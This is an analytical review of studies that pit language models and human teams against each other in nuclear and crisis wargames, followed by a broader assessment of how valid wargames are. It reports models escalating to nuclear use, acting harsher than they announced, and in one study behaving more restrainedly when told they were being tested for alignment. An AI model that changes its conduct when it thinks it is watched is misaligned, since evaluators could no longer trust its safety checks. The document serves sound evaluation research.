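In the two studies that gave AI models and people the same crisis and options, the models escalated more on some choices and less on others. Both studies tested language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The better-known results, in which models use nuclear weapons in almost every game, come from games that no human group has played. In those games, how often a model escalates depends heavily on the rules, the instructions and the language it reasons in.

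### The Hoover game with AI players

Lamparth and colleagues had both human teams and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) play the Hoover Institution's game about an AI weapon and a stand-off near Taiwan. In each run, one model wrote a discussion among six invented team members and then listed the team's decisions. It received the same briefing and options as the human teams, plus a profile of each invented member. Models and people never played each other.

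Teams could choose among 21 actions over the two moves. The table shows how many of these actions each model chose about as often as the human teams did, and how often teams followed a de-escalatory first plan with an aggressive one.

| | Actions chosen about as often as humans chose them | Aggressive second plan after a de-escalatory first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
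| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

The oldest model matched the humans on the most actions, but a match means only that the difference was not statistically significant. The last column may exaggerate the models' aggressiveness, because they chose more actions per game than people did. The researchers defined aggression broadly, so a longer list of actions was more likely to include one that counted as aggressive.

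The models were more aggressive than the experts on some actions and more cautious on others. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to switch on the AI weapon, but only to pick targets, not to fire by itself. After the accident in the second move, all three favoured a surge in defence production. GPT-3.5 also leaned towards calling up reserves or a draft, GPT-4 towards domestic intelligence-gathering and GPT-4o towards covert operations.

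Whether the models looked more aggressive than people overall depended on how much discussion they wrote first. When Lamparth and colleagues asked directly for a team's decisions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave milder plans than the human teams. They came closer to the human level as they wrote more dialogue, while GPT-4o tended to go beyond it. The researchers chose about 1,050 words of dialogue per move for their main comparison after seeing these results.

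The dialogue was poor. The invented players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the model that they should, a result the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the decisions. In the drone and nuclear command games, by contrast, human players talked their more aggressive teammates out of attacks. A model that writes the dialogue for all six players doesn't reproduce that check, so it is a doubtful substitute for a cabinet even where its choices match those of human players.

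### Business students and six newer models

The other direct comparison, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), used four exercises that American universities had run with MBA students. The exercises concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. Each group of students played one government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. The researchers gave the same briefings and menus to Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus.

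In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so by the second round the models agreed with them about as often as chance would predict.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops. Their published prompt points to a simpler explanation. It has the model choose both rounds' actions for every country in a single answer, whereas the students chose their second actions after hearing and discussing the results of the first. The models may therefore have planned their second actions without knowing those results.

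The instructors had also rated each option's severity on a six-level scale. Models and students both chose harsher actions in the second round, and the students' choices fell in the middle of the models' range. Among the models, severity rose most for Mistral and least for Qwen. This is the best evidence against the claim that models generally escalate more than people, although MBA students are not crisis experts and three of the four exercises offered only two rounds in which to escalate.

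### Eight nations, fourteen days

Much of the concern about models and escalation goes back to an experiment without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one model run eight invented nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the model wrote out private reasoning for each nation and chose its actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. Each game began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack.

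The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. All five escalated at some point, often suddenly, and they tended to build up arms against each other even in the peaceful scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions remained more common than escalatory ones. It also reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, and that better reasoning did not reduce it.

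Some of the conflict in the study came from its set-up. Rivera and colleagues modelled the nations on real powers and described some as wanting to change the world order, so even the peaceful scenario began with rival ambitions. They warn that their prompts probably affected the models' behaviour, and that the results are not a strong guide to how such systems generally act. Developers have long since replaced the models used in the study.

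### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear-armed state against another model. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, each model first assessed the situation and its opponent's intentions. It then forecast the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, a rule sometimes replaced a chosen action with a harsher one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

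At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The percentages in the table count both sides when a model played itself, but the win figures exclude those games.

| | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
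|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced on the low rungs of the ladder. On the middle rungs it went further than it had announced 70% of the time, and its opponents did not adjust. Gemini 3 Flash was hard to predict at every level, and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule pushed a lesser nuclear move to the top of the ladder. In one of those games it had just described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

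GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six turns as leader in open-ended games, and in all eight in games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may not be safe in another. The deadlines were part of particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

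Eight options on the ladder involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action that models took was a return to the starting line, which made up about 7% of choices. When one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game ended with a winner, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat and earned nothing for avoiding a war.

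No people played Payne's game. In the nuclear command game, about 9% of human teams chose a nuclear attack in the more serious scenario, but each team made only one plan, while Payne's models had about 16 turns per game in which they could choose one. Payne also cites Lamparth and colleagues as finding that models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants". Lamparth and colleagues conclude only that models can be more aggressive, and their results varied with dialogue length.

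### One model, three very different answers

GPT-5.2 also took part in two other nuclear studies, so we can see how much the game affects the same model's behavior.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move of a board game between Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, and Beta, which does not. A nuclear launch wins the game immediately, and Beta can't retaliate. Touchent told the models that their leadership expected them to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics.

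*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 expert-written scenarios, half of them about escalation. A real state might have to choose, for example, between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers asked each model each question five times, with the options in random order.

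| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real state on one decision | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis against another model | 64% of games |
| Touchent | Make the winning move against a defenceless rival | 93–100% of runs |

The figures measure different things, since a game offers many chances to launch. But if the turns were independent, even a 2% chance of launching on each turn would add up to only about 28% over 16 turns. The rest of the gap must come from the situations and instructions.

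League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the goals a game sets may matter more than the model. They had AI players run a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. When the players set their own aims and described their moves freely, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's.

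Other results partly support them. Touchent's models were ordered to win, and Payne told some of his that an opportunity might not come again. But models also behave differently in the same game. In the version of Touchent's game in which Alpha was already certain to win, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. In the benchmark, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, and almost all of these were threats.

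A fixed menu of options seems a weaker explanation, at least for single decisions. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, reviewers matched most of the alternatives the models proposed to options already on the list, and only one alternative included a nuclear element.

The models in the benchmark also answered inconsistently, a problem that has little to do with aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Inconsistent answers to identical questions are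 harder to defend in an adviser, although Jensen and colleagues did not test how consistent human experts would be.

### Making models more restrained

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model. They tried to reduce escalation in simple ways, by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and changing its instructions. Without these changes, their escalation score averaged 6.37 per nation.

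| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation added | – | 8% |
| Model told to weigh its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model told to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last change also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had numbered about six in ten games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict models in national security are premature because officials will use the models anyway and can control them with little effort.

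The experiment shows that instructions work on one small model, but it does not support that much optimism. All eight nations received the calming treatment, so each faced calmer neighbours, whereas a real government can't rewrite its rival's prompts. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained against opponents that were not, and it lost every time. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Lowering the temperature also won't always reduce escalation, because it makes a model's most likely answer more common. If that answer is a nuclear launch, a lower temperature will produce more launches.

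Touchent also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when instructed to reason in English and in 37% when instructed to reason in Japanese, although the rest of the prompt was in English both times. In Japanese, its reasoning often mentioned moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt never did. Reasoning in Japanese reduced launches in all three Claude models and in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the other five models launched in most runs whatever the language. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 93%, so small additions to a prompt can raise or lower a model's launch rate.

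*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the start of the prompt lowered every model's score and brought the average down from 20.7 to 7.3. The models also gave less weight to the chance of success, and civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 of the 20, up from three.

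That is a problem for anyone using wargames to check whether a model is safe, because a model may behave better in an obvious test than in use. A wargame can also make a model look less safe than it would be in use, by drawing out choices it would decline to make if an official simply asked. Touchent reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but answered when the same decision became a move in a board game.

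### A warning about advisers, or about games?

Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He is concerned instead that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Axios also reports that the American military used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not make a catastrophic decision.

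Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between AI models do not show how a nuclear crisis between people would go. Wargames exist to study human judgement, they write, and treating a contest between models as a wargame in that sense is a "category error". They also find the models' escalation unsurprising, because models are trained on texts with many examples of escalation and few of backing down. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early.

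Some evidence fits this explanation. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier, as if following the historical record. The effect of reasoning in Japanese also suggests that models draw on different associations in different languages. But models trained on much the same public writing behaved very differently in Touchent's game, so the texts can't fully explain the behaviour. Payne thinks that GPT-5.2's restraint without a deadline came from later training, in which people reward harmless answers. Panda and Reddie describe Payne as blaming that training for escalation, which is nearly the opposite of Payne's view. GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training, escalated most in Rivera and colleagues' games, which favours Payne's explanation.

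Panda and Reddie are right that these games provide little evidence about human leaders. Their objection matters less for the warning about advisers, because a government that consults a model needs to know how the model behaves. A bigger problem for that warning is that Payne's models did not advise anyone, but each ruled a state alone in a contest with a winner. The benchmark comes closer to testing advice, and in it models often recommended nuclear threats but almost never nuclear use. Without human experts' answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether the models recommended threats too often.

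League and Dawson propose an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. It would run one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying whether players choose from a menu and whether the game gives them a goal. Fixing the version matters because results go out of date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already replaced the models in Payne's games. Human teams could play the same four versions of the scenario, though far fewer times, which would show whether people also use nuclear weapons when told they have to win.

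## How far do results from wargames hold in real crises?

Wargames are a poor guide to how often leaders would take a given step, but they are more useful for showing what would make that step more or less likely. In SIGNAL, an online wargame about three invented countries, players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games. In the more serious scenario of the nuclear command game, about 9% of teams chose a nuclear attack. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Comparing two versions of the same game is safer, because anything about the game that makes all players bolder raises the rates in both versions and may not change the difference between them.

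Wargame results are misleading when the game's artificial setting changes how players react to the factor being studied. If real leaders would hold back from attacking a rival's missiles for fear of retaliation, but players attack because they face none, the game makes the attack look more tempting than it is.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that behaviour in wargames resembles real behaviour more closely than survey answers do. Tecott lists their four reasons: games absorb players, the players are often experienced, they argue with one another, and they face the consequences of their decisions. Few experiments have all four features. The drone and nuclear command games had experienced players who argued with one another, but no second move in which a plan could go wrong. SIGNAL players faced the consequences of their decisions, but each made those decisions alone, and many came from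 a university laboratory or Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

### Nobody dies in a game

Tecott doubts that any design can reproduce the stress of a decision that might destroy cities. The usual reply is that long, detailed games draw people in. Schneider and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled players coming to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". His recollection doesn't show that the players chose as leaders would have. Andrew Reddie, one of SIGNAL's designers, makes a more modest argument in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019). He says survey respondents have "no skin in the game", while players can win or lose. But SIGNAL players can lose only points, which they get for towns, resources and territory, and a player who is behind on points has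 little reason to fear a nuclear war.

Low stakes bias different results in different directions. The drone experiments depend on players caring about a dead crew, so if invented deaths move people less than real ones, the games understate how differently people would respond to losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft. The nuclear command game probably has the opposite bias, because teams that attacked the rival's missiles put no real cities at risk.

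Hypothetical deaths do have some effect on participants' views. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected number of American troops killed rose.

### Playing a part

Players know that someone is watching, and may do what they think a good commander would do or what they think the researcher wants. Designers try to limit this. In the nuclear command game, facilitators read from a script and handed out the crucial card among other intelligence papers. Letchford and colleagues kept contact between researchers and SIGNAL players to a minimum, and note that people who play anonymously online are free to act differently from how others expect a member of their organisation to act.

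Anonymity may not be an improvement, because officials in a real crisis also have colleagues watching, and a general who tries to look prudent in a game may well do the same in a real meeting. A more serious problem is that participants may guess the purpose of the study. A team that reads about a lost drone doesn't know that another team is reading about a dead crew, so it can't easily adjust its answer to suit the comparison. But the British MPs who judged a nuclear threat from Vladimir Putin and one from a computer, in either order, could see exactly what the researchers had changed.

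### Invented crises and missing rivals

Tecott also asks whether behaviour after one invented "road to war" would carry over to another. In the nuclear command game it didn't, and researchers who had run only the milder scenario would have concluded that the cyber weapon did not lead to nuclear use.

Players also usually know when a game will end. SIGNAL lasts five rounds, so nobody can take revenge for an attack in the fifth. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, reran their analysis without the final round. In games where players had only ordinary nuclear weapons, the share with nuclear use fell from 73% to 61%, so about one in six of the nuclear wars in those games had begun in the last round. A single-move game has only a last round, although many teams in the nuclear command game wrote plans that assumed the crisis would continue.

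Live opponents produce behaviour that a script cannot imitate. SIGNAL players asked each other for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, sought protection from nuclear-armed neighbours, and made and broke alliances. But a live opponent in an American game is usually another American, and Tecott considers portraying the adversary's thinking one of the hardest problems in wargaming.

Most of the samples are also American and consist of whoever the researchers could reach. The answers from India in the CNAS survey suggest that this matters, because nationality affected the difference the experiment was meant to measure. The sampling might not matter if people elsewhere were only more or less aggressive overall.

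### The same question in a game and in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum provide the best direct test of the method because they studied one question with both a wargame and a survey. They asked whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a small explosive yield or produce an electromagnetic pulse, make nuclear use more likely. Supporters think these weapons make threats more believable and so prevent war. Critics think smaller weapons are easier to use, and that a rival who sees one coming can't tell it from a large one.

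The researchers analysed 425 games of SIGNAL with 1,275 players. In each game, two of the three countries had nuclear weapons. In 209 games, those countries had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six spaces on the map. In the other 216, both also had low-yield weapons, which destroyed one space, and pulse weapons, which disabled whatever stood on a single space.

In the survey, 208 people advised the leader of a fictional state through three episodes: a rival's plan to build a military base nearby, a cyberattack of unknown origin, and a nuclear threat. They could recommend as many responses as they liked. The percentages below are converted from the regression coefficients that Reddie and Goldblum report.

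| | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons as well | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: nuclear weapons used | 73% | 73% | No |
| Game: used before the final round | 61% | 66% | No |
| Survey: nuclear use recommended | 33% | 64% | Yes |
| Survey: nuclear use among top five recommendations | 30% | 52% | Yes |
| Survey: nuclear use as top recommendation | 9% | 15% | No |

Tailored weapons roughly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended nuclear use. In the game, they raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, or by 24% without the final round, and chance could easily have produced either figure. The 2% estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from odds a third lower to odds 57% higher. But even a 57% increase is smaller than the effect in the survey, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results.

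Part of the gap between the survey and SIGNAL results may come from the survey's design. Respondents with tailored weapons had more nuclear options on their list and could tick several. The difference between them and other respondents shrinks as the count narrows to the options people most wanted. A short survey also draws attention to a new weapon, whereas a SIGNAL player has towns to build and neighbours to bargain with. Most SIGNAL players were also in games that went nuclear anyway, so a new weapon could make less difference.

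Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, suggest other reasons for the game's result: the two nuclear states were equals, and having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than having a particular kind. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that games with tailored weapons escalated faster once fighting began, which a measure of whether anyone used a nuclear weapon would miss.

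Real-world evidence cannot settle whether the game or the survey is right. Only one country has used nuclear weapons in war, and no other country had any at the time (Popular Science, *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*). The comparison shows, however, that the size of an effect can depend heavily on the method.

This matters for findings that rest on surveys alone, such as the harsher reaction to accidents involving AI weapons and the British responses to automated nuclear threats. The direction of those results is more reliable than their size, particularly when the researchers changed one striking fact in a short text. But surveys don't always show larger effects than wargames. In Lin-Greenberg's study, the drone made more difference to the responses of the seven wargame teams than to those of the officers who answered the survey.

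### Do experts choose differently from everyone else?

Experts are scarce, so it would help to know whether students or members of the public can stand in for them. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and officers. The two groups reacted differently to only 19 of 162 treatments, after a correction for the number of tests.

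Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that this result survived many checks, but they doubt how much it shows. If a treatment affects neither elites nor the public, the two groups will seem to react alike, and only 28 of the treatments had a clear effect on the public. Elites and the public reacted differently to 12 of those 28 (43%).

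That figure may be too high. Selecting the treatments that worked on the public favours cases in which chance exaggerated the public's reaction, and these are the cases most likely to show a gap between the public and elites. The true share is probably between 12% and 43%. Among people who had received no treatment, Guntermann and Lenz found that the choices of elites and the public were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. Experts may therefore make much the same choices as everyone else before learning a new fact but respond to it differently, and experimental wargames measure that response.

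In SIGNAL, players' education, work in national security and self-reported knowledge of nuclear issues made little difference to whether a game went nuclear. Players who reported such knowledge had about 26% lower odds of being the first to use nuclear weapons, but the evidence for this is weak. Women's odds were about 28% lower than men's, and the evidence for this is stronger. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance.

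The nuclear command game also showed no clear effect of having a nuclear specialist on the team. Ordinary players therefore seem a reasonable substitute for experts when the outcome is a simple choice between restraint and force. They are less suitable when the outcome is a detailed plan, which depends on knowing what ships, missiles or malware can do. It is also uncertain how well the experts represent leaders, because most of those in the games were officers, officials or analysts, who advise on wars but do not decide to start them.

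### Do teams choose differently from individuals?

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on mental habits that make people more warlike: dismissing an offer because a rival made it, assuming that any harm a rival causes is deliberate, and gambling to avoid a loss. Groups were as prone to these habits as individuals, whether one member had the final say or all had an equal voice. This supports using surveys of individuals to study group decisions, at least for biases of this kind.

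The wargame transcripts seem to show the opposite, since teammates repeatedly talked aggressive players out of an attack. Both can be true, because a group can overrule its most extreme member and still keep a bias that most of its members share.

Group decisions can also widen the difference between responses to two versions of a crisis, even if no one changes their mind. In Lin-Greenberg's survey, 57% of officers would bomb the missile site after a pilot's death and 21% after the loss of a drone. If they simply voted in teams of five, a majority would favour bombing in about 63% of teams in the first case and about 7% in the second, widening the gap from 36 to 56 percentage points. This could explain much of why the drone games showed a sharper difference between the two cases than the survey did. Real teams rarely just vote, though, and higher-ranking members' opinions count for more.

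How a group decides also affects its behaviour. In the model in *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making*, a voting rule can make a group bluff more or less than standard theory predicts, depending on what each side stands to gain. Results from a laboratory experiment that varied group size and voting rules broadly fitted the model. A team of equals with half an hour to agree therefore only roughly represents a cabinet whose president listens to everyone and then decides alone. Reddie and Goldblum leave open whether teams would have played SIGNAL differently from individuals.

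### How many teams would it take?

Suppose that 10% of teams use nuclear weapons in a crisis without some new technology, and 20% do so with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of teams they need for each version is then roughly

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

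The factor 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and 80% power, the bracket measures how much results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. A more exact formula gives 199 teams per version, so comparing two versions takes about 400 teams, or 2,000 players at five per team. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 15%, would take nearly 700 teams per version.

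The nuclear command game took two years to reach 115 teams. At that pace, reaching 400 would take about seven years, and the technology might be out of date by then. The table shows what effects the experiments could have detected if 10% of the control group had taken the step being measured.

| Experiment | Teams or games in each version | Smallest rise from 10% with an 80% chance of detection |
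|---|---|---|
| Drone shootdown | 4 and 3 teams | None |
| Hoover Institution, AI weapon | About 24 teams | To about 45% |
| Nuclear command, teams with and without the cyber weapon | 50 and 47 teams | To about 33% |
| SIGNAL | 209 and 216 games | To about 20% |

With seven teams, even a rise from 10% to 100% would produce a significant result only about two times in three.

A null result from a small wargame is weak evidence that there is no effect. Significant effects from small games are often exaggerated, because only a large difference can reach significance with so few teams. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it tests for.

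SIGNAL reached the necessary sample size by giving up the experienced players and team discussions that make other games persuasive. Researchers can manage with fewer teams if they grade each plan for severity, because a scale provides more information than a yes-or-no measure. They can also run the same game at several universities and pool the results.

### What a single game can still show

A single game, such as RAND's on autonomous systems, can show that a path to war is possible, but not how likely it is. Games also reveal players' reasons, which counting their choices would not, however large the sample. Lin-Greenberg found that officers who lost a drone still worried about looking weak, and Schneider and colleagues found that some teams regarded a cyberattack on nuclear command as discreet and mild. These reasons are useful even if the percentages are wrong, because a government can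 check whether its own advisers think the same way.

Some games have changed what officials believed. Rautenbach describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and a ruined world. It shocked the participants and, in his account, helped move American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. The game didn't prove that escalation always runs out of control, since other players might have stopped. But planners who had assumed they could keep a nuclear war limited had seen that assumption fail in the game, and they now had to defend it.

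In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, a group of experienced American wargamers, argue that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid but misleads its sponsor. They borrow three warning signs from research on scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, their careers depend on it, and nobody expects to be able to repeat the result exactly. They say all three are present in military wargaming. They recommend that the sponsor's side must be able to lose, that sponsors should play the enemy and never their own side, and that independent reviewers should examine the design.

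### Should wargames be experiments at all?

Many professional wargame designers doubt that results from wargames hold up well in real crises. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that wargames are valuable because they make people decide in a competitive situation, and that they are not a method for producing numbers from which to predict trends. A practitioner writing in War on the Rocks adds that a rigorous wargame is usually not the same as effective wargaming. Some of that writer's most influential games were hasty and lightly adjudicated. They worked because the sponsors kept thinking about them, with help from colleagues and follow-up research.

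This is a fair account of what makes a game influential, but people can draw the wrong lesson from an influential game. An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that organisers who decide the results of moves can steer a game towards the conclusion a sponsor wants, perhaps to justify a weapons programme. It recommends controlled experiments as the remedy. Experiments make such steering harder because other researchers can repeat them, but they don't prevent it, since whoever writes the scenario still decides which question the players face.

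Booth and Reddie defend the experiments on the ground that, to some extent, the alternative is no data at all. That is a good reason to run them but a weaker reason to rely on their results, since a precise figure from an unrealistic game can do more harm than admitting ignorance. Tecott thinks advocates are sometimes too modest when they say that games can explain behaviour but not predict it. A tested explanation of why players attack should help us judge when attacks are more likely.

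Reinhardt and colleagues propose using traditional games to produce ideas and experiments to test them. Predelegation, which came up in the nuclear command game, is an obvious candidate for such a test. Nobody has yet told half the teams that the rival's commanders may launch without further orders, and observed whether those teams still attack its command system.
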